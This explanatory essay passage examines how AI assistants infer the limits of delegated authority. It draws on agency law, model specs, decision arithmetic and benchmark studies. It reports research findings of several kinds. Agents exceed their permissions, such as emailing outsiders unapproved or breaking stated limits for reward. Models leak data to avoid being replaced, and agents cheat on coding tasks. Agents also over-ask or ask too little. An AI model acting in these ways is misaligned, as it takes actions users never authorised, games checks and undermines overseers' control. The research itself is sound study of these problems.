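Past dealings can be evidence of authority because a principal can show consent through conduct as well as words. Singapore Law Watch explains that Singapore courts, applying a similar doctrine, infer implied authority from the parties' conduct and the circumstances, most commonly when someone has been appointed to a position. If an office manager has ordered paper every month for a year and the owner has always paid the bill, the manager can reasonably believe that the owner wants next month's paper too. The same history is much weaker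 evidence that the owner wants new desks. It also stops counting once the owner says to buy no more paper, because authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when acting.

### Where an AI differs from a human agent

Zhang and colleagues apply the Restatement's definition of agency to AI agents, and much of it fits. Like a human agent, an assistant has only the principal's words, conduct and circumstances to work from, and it must fill in necessary steps that nobody mentioned.

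One difference is that overreach depends on what the principal intended, whereas actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe. Suppose a user says "archive the marketing mail", meaning only promotions, and the assistant archives a shop's newsletter. A human agent who did this would probably have had actual authority, because many people would call that newsletter marketing. It is still overreach, because the user wanted to keep the newsletter. A developer investigating such a case should ask both whether the assistant acted as the user intended and whether its interpretation was reasonable. If the interpretation was reasonable, the developer may need to get clearer instructions from users, since better reasoning would not have prevented the mistake.

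The comparison is weaker in other respects. Legal agency requires the agent's consent, and an AI system is not a legal person that can consent or pay damages. A court can hear both sides and take months to decide, but an assistant has to judge its own authority before it acts, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon.

The most serious difficulty is with the reasonable-person standard. Pat and Anne both know what auctioneers do, so Pat doesn't need to explain. People agree much less about what mail assistants do. Some of the students mentioned earlier were surprised that an agent had written a file to their folder, although its designers presumably considered this an ordinary step. Without a shared custom, "what a reasonable agent would understand" gives an AI less guidance than it gives an auctioneer.

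### What model specs say when instructions run out

A model spec can provide some of what custom otherwise would. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec asked models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, taking account of context, background knowledge and the user's history. But they were never to pursue goals not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user was having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant could suggest what to say but could not itself message the colleague.

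The 2025 version also told models to assume by default that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid asking trivial questions. That assumption gives an assistant part of the prior it needs to dismiss far-fetched rules, such as one that reverses after today.

For longer tasks, OpenAI required a scope of autonomy that both the user and the assistant understood. It had to cover which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when the assistant had to pause for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant states its interpretation, including non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. The user never mentioned the budget or the deadline, so the reply lets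 the user accept or reject the assistant's guesses. Once they had agreed on the scope, the assistant had to stay within it even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's interest.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a later version of its Model Spec, reorganised around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rejects both a model that only follows instructions literally, which is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model may raise something the user seems to have overlooked, but it should not treat its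 prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision.

This matters when the user has never thought about an action, such as unsubscribing from the shops' mailing lists. Under the new passage, an assistant that is almost certain the user would agree has a good reason to suggest unsubscribing, but not permission to do it.

The revision also has a new subsection on context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site, describes several of its rules:

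- A request made in one situation is not a standing preference unless the user says so.
- The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred.
- An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
- When a case is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying a bill with changed bank details. The bill may otherwise look like earlier ones, but the user's permission to pay those may not cover sending money to a new account.

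The Spec also gives each of its rules a level of authority, which affects what examples alone can change. A user can override a *guideline* implicitly, for instance through past behaviour, but can override a *user-level* rule only explicitly. Nobody can override a *root* rule. The 2026 revision moved the rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, a change Mowshowitz regrets. A user can now explicitly tell the assistant not to worry about some side effect. But if the user has only deleted a lot of mail carelessly, the assistant should not conclude that it may be careless too.

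Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Three similar promotions have the same weakness, since none is near the edge of the scope. But better examples would not guarantee good behaviour. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

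### Two requests in one email

Two experiments in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) show how agents handle vague permissions. The paper is mainly about attackers, but these experiments have none. It starts from *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, passing on information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it may be shared. A doctor can properly send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to an agent's actions, and treat what the user has delegated as one of the conditions.

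A single email can contain two requests that need different answers under these norms. A test of this used 100 scenarios in 50 professional fields. In each, an agent working as somebody's assistant receives an email in which a colleague forwards a message from outside the organisation. The colleague asks for an internal action that the agent may take, such as creating a ticket, and for a reply to the outside contact that the agent's principal has not approved. The reply might commit the organisation to a supplier or disclose someone's pay to a recruiter. Nothing labels the contact as an outsider, so the agent has to work this out from the email addresses.

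When the principal described only what the agent could do, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outside contact in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the agents treated permission for one request as covering the other because both arrived in the same thread. When the principal added that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote to the contact, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of scenarios. All the models still completed the internal action at high rates.

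One sentence about what was forbidden therefore helped a great deal, with little downside in these scenarios. But the sentence covered exactly the mistake the experiment tested for. A real user would have to foresee that mistake, just as the trainers in the burrito example would have to foresee each poison. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that users who set too many boundaries could make an agent less helpful, for example if it refuses every ambiguous request.

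### Why a history of permitted requests narrows the scope

The other experiment looked at what agents learn from earlier requests. Each of its 300 scenarios, set in email, coding, project management or finance, has three stages:

1. The user lets the agent handle a certain kind of request from another person, without saying what the permission excludes.
2. That person makes 1, 3, 5 or 10 requests that fall within the permission.
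3. The person makes one request that falls outside it.

In 82 scenarios the last request was for a different kind of action with a similar risk, and in 89 it was for something riskier. In the other 129 it involved destroying something, impersonating someone or leaking data. The researchers compared how often each model carried out this request with and without the second stage:

| Model | Without a history | With a history |
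|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The history did not make the models avoid acting in general. When the user had permitted the final request, the models carried it out at least 91.6% of the time without a history and at least 93.0% with one.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that an agent with no history interprets a vague permission broadly because it has nothing to help it tell which requests the permission covers. The size principle would explain why a history helps. Suppose the permission could cover either 5 kinds of request or 20, and every request so far has been one of the 5. If the requests are random draws from whatever the user permitted, one request favours the narrower permission by 4 to 1, and ten favour it by about a million to one.

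This assumes that the other person knows what the user permitted and chooses requests that fit. If a colleague asks for whatever comes up, ten requests about meeting times may show only that the colleague had ten meetings to arrange. The models may also have reacted to how unusual the final request looked after several similar ones, without inferring anything about the permission. The percentages combine histories of different lengths, so they do not show whether ten requests narrowed the scope more than one did.

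### When a history widens the scope by mistake

All the earlier requests in this experiment were legitimate and within the permission, so we can infer little from the results about what happens when a history is misleading. Suppose a user approves archiving a newsletter, an order confirmation, a delivery notice and a bank statement, in that order. Each message differs only slightly from the one before, but together they rule out narrower rules such as "archive any promotional email" and "archive any bulk mail". The assistant might conclude that it can archive anything a computer sent, including a fraud warning from the bank. That is far too broad if the user meant each approval to cover only that message.

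The assistant can make this worse if it records a guess, such as "the user wants automated mail archived", as though the user had said it, because it will then treat the guess as an instruction the next time it has to decide. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that a third party could influence the early requests to get the agent to accept a broader permission later. The Spec's distinction between stated and inferred preferences offers some protection, because the assistant can go back to what the user said.

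Even a real approval can be poor evidence. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that an assistant that keeps asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. Someone who has approved forty promotions in a row may approve the forty-first message without reading it, and that approval will look the same as the others in the assistant's records.

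## Deciding whether to act, ask or refrain

An assistant that isn't sure whether an earlier approval covers the next message can go ahead, ask the user, or leave the message alone. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be in scope and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A rule for a single action

Let $p$ be the probability that the action is in scope, $B$ its benefit if it is, $L$ the loss if it isn't, and $c$ the cost to the user of answering a question. Assume for now that the user always answers correctly and that the assistant acts only if the answer is yes. The three options are then worth:

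| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | $pB - (1-p)L$ |
| Ask | $pB - c$ |
| Refrain | $0$ |

Asking is better than refraining when $p$ is above $c/B$. It is better than acting when $(1-p)L$ is more than $c$. So the assistant should ask when

$$\frac{c}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If no value of $p$ satisfies both conditions, a question is never worth its cost, and the assistant should act whenever $p$ is above $L/(B+L)$. With $B = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the rule gives:

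| Loss $L$ | Refrain if $p$ is | Ask if $p$ is | Act if $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.09 | never | above 0.09 |
| 0.2 | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 1 | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| 50 | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.998 | above 0.998 |

A larger loss raises the probability needed to act without asking. It doesn't make asking less attractive than refraining, because a correct answer removes the risk however large the loss is.

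With sensible priors, the three archived promotions gave a probability of about 0.79 that the assistant is allowed to archive a fourth shop's promotion. Archiving is easy to undo, so $L$ might be 0.2, and the assistant should go ahead. If it were equally sure that it was allowed to permanently delete the promotion, with $L$ at 50, it should ask. The probability that it is allowed to archive a newsletter was 0.006, so it should leave the newsletter alone.

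But one answer can settle many cases. Suppose 800 promotions from other shops are waiting, and whether to archive them all depends on the same unknown fact about the user's intentions. Archiving them without asking is worth about 598, while asking once first is worth about 632, so the assistant should ask, although it wouldn't for a single message. Even asking about newsletters becomes worthwhile once 17 are waiting. To get this benefit, the assistant has to ask about the kind of message, much as the coffee-carrying robot named the feature it was unsure about.

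Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general rule for any question $q$ with several possible answers $y$. If $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ is what the agent would believe after hearing $y$, the agent should ask when

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) > c.$$

Under this rule, a question has no value if its answer would not change the action, however uncertain the agent is. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14. The best fixed confidence threshold, under which the model kept asking until it was 90% sure, scored 11.49. A fixed threshold can't suit both low and high stakes, as the table above also suggests. The game supplied the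 possible answers and the value of each, but an assistant working in an inbox has to estimate both.

### Safer actions, wrong answers and overconfidence

A less drastic action is often available. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that it may delete a promotion, with $B = 1$ and $L = 50$. Deleting is worth −4.1 and asking is worth 0.8. Archiving might provide 0.85 of the benefit, with a 99% chance of being in scope and a loss of 0.2 if it isn't. Archiving is then worth 0.84, slightly more than asking. The assistant can still mention deletion in its next summary.

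Being able to undo an action reduces $L$, but only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If undoing a deletion costs 0.1 and the user notices with probability $r$, the expected loss is

$$0.1r + 50(1-r).$$

If the user notices 99% of mistakes, the loss falls from 50 to about 0.6, and the assistant can act without asking once $p$ is above 0.83. If the user notices only 90%, the loss is about 5.1 and $p$ has to be above 0.98. Keeping deleted mail for 30 days therefore protects users much less if they never look in the folder.

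Users also give wrong answers. If the user mistakenly approves a fraction $e$ of out-of-scope actions, but never refuses one they want, asking is worth

$$pB - (1-p)eL - c.$$

In the deletion example, this is 0.7 when $e$ is 2%, but it falls below zero once $e$ passes 16%. The assistant should then leave the promotion alone, because a yes gives it too little information. People who answer too many requests may well approve them this carelessly.

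The most serious problem is a wrong value of $p$. Suppose an assistant says it is 99.9% sure in cases where it is right 95% of the time. If $L$ is 50, it will delete under the rule, even though deleting is worth −1.55 and asking is worth 0.85. Overconfidence matters much less when the stakes are low. If $L$ is 1 and the assistant acts because it says it is 95% sure, but it is right only 85% of the time, it loses only 0.05 compared with asking.

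The confidence needed for high-stakes actions is also the hardest to check. To be 95% sure that an assistant errs in fewer than 1 in 500 cases, a developer would need to see about 1,500 consecutive cases without an error. As a precaution, the assistant can reserve some probability for scopes it hasn't considered. If it reserves 1% for scopes that forbid the action, $p$ can never exceed 0.99, however clear the case looks. With $c$ at 0.1, the assistant will then never take an action with a loss above 10 without asking.

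### Learners that are allowed to ask

The rule applies to one question at a time. It doesn't establish how many questions a learner will need in total, or whether the learner can ever stop asking. Several theories address both issues, each under different assumptions.

The strictest approach, described earlier, comes from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). Even if an opponent chooses the cases and their order, with high probability every answer the learner gives must be accurate, and the learner may ask only a limited number of questions. For a finite list of $|H|$ rules that includes the true one, that limit is $|H| - 1$ questions.

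In one example, a bar has $n$ regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. A learner that memorised the result for each group of customers might have to ask $2^n$ questions, or 1,024 for ten regulars, while one that knows this rule but not which two regulars it involves needs at most $n(n-1)$, or 90.

For some kinds of rule, never being wrong can take a very large number of questions. Suppose the scope is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "promotional, from a shop, and expired", chosen from $n$ yes-or-no features. Li and colleagues note that a learner that must never err may need a number of questions that grows like $2^{n/2}$, or around a thousand for 20 features. A learner that assumes "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, or 21 for the same 20 features. These mistakes are all underreach, because the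 learner is wrong only when the true answer is yes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make some mistakes in exchange for asking less.

Other theories cover agents whose actions change what happens next. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns which of many models of the world is true. The agent considers only the most probable models, enough to make up a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%. It chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan might earn nothing.

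The guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For any event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the agent probably never causes it first. The proof imagines a model $\mu_E$ that matches the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. No experience can count against $\mu_E$ while $E$ has not happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it seriously and avoids $E$. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

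$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. If the denominator is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.99999.

Nobody has to describe the dangerous events in advance, so nobody would have to list every poison in the burrito example. But the agent's models must include the true model of the world, and the calculation is generally intractable. The probability that the agent consults the mentor approaches zero over time, but there is no limit on how many questions it may ask first. The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has happened. If the user has deleted one voucher, the guarantee no longer covers "a voucher gets deleted", though it may still cover "a valid voucher gets deleted".

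Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply similar caution to an agent that copies a person. The agent keeps several plausible models of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It uses the leftover probability to ask. For example:

| | Archive | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the user | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
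| Second model of the user | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| What the agent does | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

As the models' predictions converge, the agent asks less. If the true model is on the list and the agent considers enough models, an event that would be very unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the agent in charge. In a simulated travel agency, clients left if their restaurant recommendations were clearly not to their taste. Over 20 runs, the agent asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the time, and no client left. The theory gives a much weaker guarantee, because for these settings its limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is more than $10^{44}$, which no run of this length could reach.

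*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the list of world models. It treats the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding irreparable harm and multiplies the payoffs together, so good results at other steps can't make up for one disaster. Its main assumption is that knowledge transfers between similar cases. If the mentor's action was right in one case, using it in a similar case adds at most a small risk, proportional to the distance between the two cases.

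Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls towards zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The opponent can divide the possible cases into so many separate regions that the agent hasn't asked about most of them and has to guess.

The agent can succeed if it also knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, without catastrophes. It mostly follows its best guess at the policy, asks at random now and then, and always asks when a case is far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Over $T$ steps with $n$ features, its extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, while its questions grow like

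$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would require about 100,000 questions if each case has one feature and 720,000 if it has ten. The share of steps that need a question approaches zero, but far too slowly for a mail assistant. The agent also decides when to ask by measuring how unfamiliar a case is. If that measure ignores expiry dates, the assumption about similar cases fails for vouchers.

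### Whether language models ask

Language models have no such guarantees, but researchers can measure whether they ask at sensible times. For *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 500 software problems with much of the detail missing. Another copy of GPT-4o played a user who knew the full version. The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered to 89% of its success rate on the full problems, and Llama 3.1 70B to 54%.

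The researchers then mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the agents decide. These are the results for the prompts that encouraged questions least and most:

| Model | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Missed questions, neutral prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt | Missed questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
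| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A question counts as needless if the problem was already complete, and as missed if the problem was incomplete and the model didn't ask. Stronger encouragement to ask made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. When Qwen had to ask, it averaged 6.02 questions per problem, compared with 4.03 for Claude Sonnet 4, but gained barely more information. Claude tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there.

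These models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that mostly become visible only once work has begun. A tool answered any question that targeted a gap and called all others irrelevant. The main score combines the share of gaps the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5%. On the database tasks, with three attempts each, the results were:

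| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The benchmark is deliberately strict, and a model fails a task if it misses a single gap. An agent also can't ask everything at the start, because it may not notice some gaps until it explores. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the written description of the database tasks and couldn't explore, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

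Most of this work tests missing facts about the job, whereas a mandate also has limits. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separate the two. They made six incomplete versions of 48 tasks, with a vague or missing goal, context or set of restrictions. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four *harnesses*, the software that runs a model as an agent, for a total of 20,160 runs. Some of the results were:

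| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is partly unfair to the agents, because nobody had told them about the restrictions. The row above it is better evidence of poor judgement, since those agents had some sign of a limit. In both cases the agents rarely asked. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that did ask had received complete instructions, success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only by about 3 when the restrictions were vague or missing.

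This is probably because an agent gets stuck without a goal but can finish the job without knowing what is forbidden. In the second case nothing interrupts it, so it acts as if $p$ were close to 1 without considering whether it is. The CoinRun agent that asked for help mostly at the far wall, after passing the coin, had a similar problem.

The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining it. Getting it to ask useful questions is harder. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help.

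Needless questions do harm that these scores only partly measure. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that such questions make the user switch attention, stop the work until an answer arrives and, when there are too many, erode the user's confidence in the agent. They removed details from longer tasks and ran agents on the altered versions to see which details mattered, since agents can sometimes infer what is missing. In one set of tool-use tasks, removing two details cut Claude Opus 4.5's success from 100% to 38.7%, and letting it ask restored 41.9 points. With one detail removed, asking restored only 13.2 points. They also found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and Gemini models too little, so the same instruction to "ask when unsure" would need to make GPT-5.2 ask less and Gemini models ask more.

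### The argument over excessive caution

A common objection to cautious inference is that an agent that always adopts the narrowest reading is useless. It would archive mail from three shops and leave the other 800 promotions in the inbox. In terms of the rule, such an agent treats every possible mistake as infinitely bad. Too much caution can also be a problem in planning, and Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

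The usual reply is that caution should vary with the stakes. The assistant can interpret "carry on like this" broadly when it archives and narrowly when it deletes, even though its evidence about the user is the same. The arithmetic seems right to me, but it relies on the assistant's estimate of $L$, which can be wrong for the same reason as its estimate of $p$.

If Claude Code mistook the backup that held the only copy of the passwords for junk, deleting it would have seemed harmless. A safer policy is to set $L$ by the type of action, so that a permanent deletion counts as serious even when the file looks worthless. $L$ should also never be zero. Emily lost nothing when an agent deleted her promotions without permission, but she still had to check what it had done.

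A narrow reading also limits the assistant less if corrections can widen it. The learner that assumed "no" whenever it was unsure needed at most 21 corrections for 20 features, and it never overreached. That result requires a scope made of simple conditions and a user who points out what the assistant has missed. Both are plausible for an inbox, where the user can easily see unarchived promotions, but less so for a long task that runs overnight.

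The rule so far also assumes that refraining costs nothing, and sometimes it does real damage, as it did to the user who lost a flat and a holding deposit when the system halted. If doing nothing costs $D$ when the user wanted the action, and there is no time to ask, the assistant should act when

$$p > \frac{L}{B + D + L}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $L = 5$, the threshold is 0.83 if $D$ is zero, but 0.19 if $D$ is 20. An assistant that follows this formula will take actions that are probably out of scope whenever it believes the situation is urgent enough, and it may also misjudge the urgency. The user can avoid depending on the assistant's judgment of urgency by saying in advance what it may do if it can't reach them.

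## Training a model to infer scope conservatively

Instructions given in advance cover only what the user foresees. A developer can instead train a model to start every task with better guesses about the limits of what it is permitted to do. This training has to add information that ordinary examples leave out, because different goals can fit the same examples, however many there are, as happened in CoinRun.

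### Situations that separate rival goals

The CoinRun researchers could add levels that separated the two goals because they already knew which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find such levels without knowing the rival goal. It relies on *regret*, which is the gap between the best reward that any agent could expect in a level and the reward that this agent can expect:

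$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret training* adds an adversary, a second program that picks the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent learns to make that regret small:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Suppose again that only one training mailbox in 1,000 contains a newsletter its owner wants to keep. If an assistant archives all bulk mail, the adversary would give it that mailbox repeatedly, and its average loss could then be as high as 1 instead of 0.001. An adversary that looked for low rewards instead of high regret could waste training on mailboxes where every possible assistant does badly.

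The guarantee assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about a level. Such an agent could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one it meets after training. But two users with identical mailboxes may archive the same three promotions and want different things done with newsletters. An assistant can't do its best for both without asking, so some regret remains however long it trains.

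Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse that earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods needed only 1%, and some needed less. In a second kind of maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough even for ordinary training, so developers can't rely on a single percentage of such examples.

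The simplest of these methods stores high-regret mazes and returns to them. A more flexible method also edits the stored mazes to make similar ones. When the more flexible method could calculate the best achievable reward exactly, it worked well in all three kinds of maze, even when only 1 training maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

Usually nobody can calculate that, so the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward from the best result so far. This failed in the third kind of maze, where the mouse collected keys to open chests and could learn to hoard keys. Mazes with few chests would have exposed the hoarding, but the mouse rarely did well in them by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the best possible reward in those mazes, and the flexible method did worse than ordinary training.

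The approach assumes that the developer can generate situations that separate the goals and can reward the agent correctly in them. For a mail assistant, a generator could easily add newsletters to practice mailboxes. Rewarding the agent correctly is harder, because somebody would have to know whether each mailbox's owner wanted the newsletters archived.

### Near misses and matched pairs

A *near miss* is a negative example that closely resembles a positive one, such as a valid voucher next to an expired one. To teach scope, a developer can also keep the mailbox the same and change only what the user delegates, from "archive the promotions" to "tell me which promotions you'd archive". A model that bases its action only on the mail will get one of these cases wrong.

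Training on half of such a pair can teach the wrong rule. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) examines agents that keep learning from their users' feedback. During learning, the user always asks the agent to carry out a task described in outside text, and responds positively when it does. In the test, the request includes the same text but doesn't ask for the task, and the agent may carry it out anyway. Similarly, a mail assistant whose user often thanks it for filling in emailed forms might fill one in when asked only for a summary.

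It is just as easy to train a model to ask for clarification too often. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on examples of unclear requests followed by sensible questions. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable by itself, but the training data had no clear requests from which the model could learn when to answer directly. The researchers now have a language model scan batches of training conversations for recurring patterns and count how often each one appears, to catch such problems before training.

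Some developers train a model to recognize both when to involve the user and when to go ahead. The phone agent in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) can ask a question when an instruction is ambiguous, and can hand control back to the user before a step such as a payment or a deletion. It could already do both before fine-tuning, which taught it when to do so and when to proceed. According to the report, its demonstrations cover only a fraction of what happens on a real phone.

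In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built pairs of task versions that differ only in what the agent is authorised to do. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs with its own resources and an outside service. One version limits how much the agent may use the service, and the other permits more. In both versions, the service accepts the extra requests and the resulting work earns the same reward.

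The contrast failed to help when the reward didn't reflect it, because a near miss is useful only if the training marks it as a miss. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks offered more reward for breaking the limit than for any permitted strategy. After 128 updates, the model broke the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts on the computing task, although the instructions stated the limit.

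### Teaching the reasons before the examples

When a developer can't include every distinguishing case, an explanation may settle some of the missing ones. *Model spec midtraining* adds a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. In this stage, the model reads synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it. This is rather like changing the prior probabilities in Tenenbaum's model, so the same examples can then support a different hypothesis.

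Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a model can generalize differently from the same examples depending on which explanation of them it was trained on first. They wrote two specs for an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. One attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Without the cheese conversations, the documents had a weaker effect.

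They then tried a more serious problem. In the tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

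| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the model's reasoning, without documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents first also let the models reach a given level of safety with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples. This advantage may not last as developers add more data. With the largest sets of conversations (up to 80,000), Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning.

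Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations, and one added detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations worked better at keeping models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. With Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% under the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

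A different form of midtraining had much less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes experiments with a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that faced a choice and acted well, another on the same number about systems that acted badly, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

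On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good behaviour and the copy that had read about bad behaviour mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. In agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

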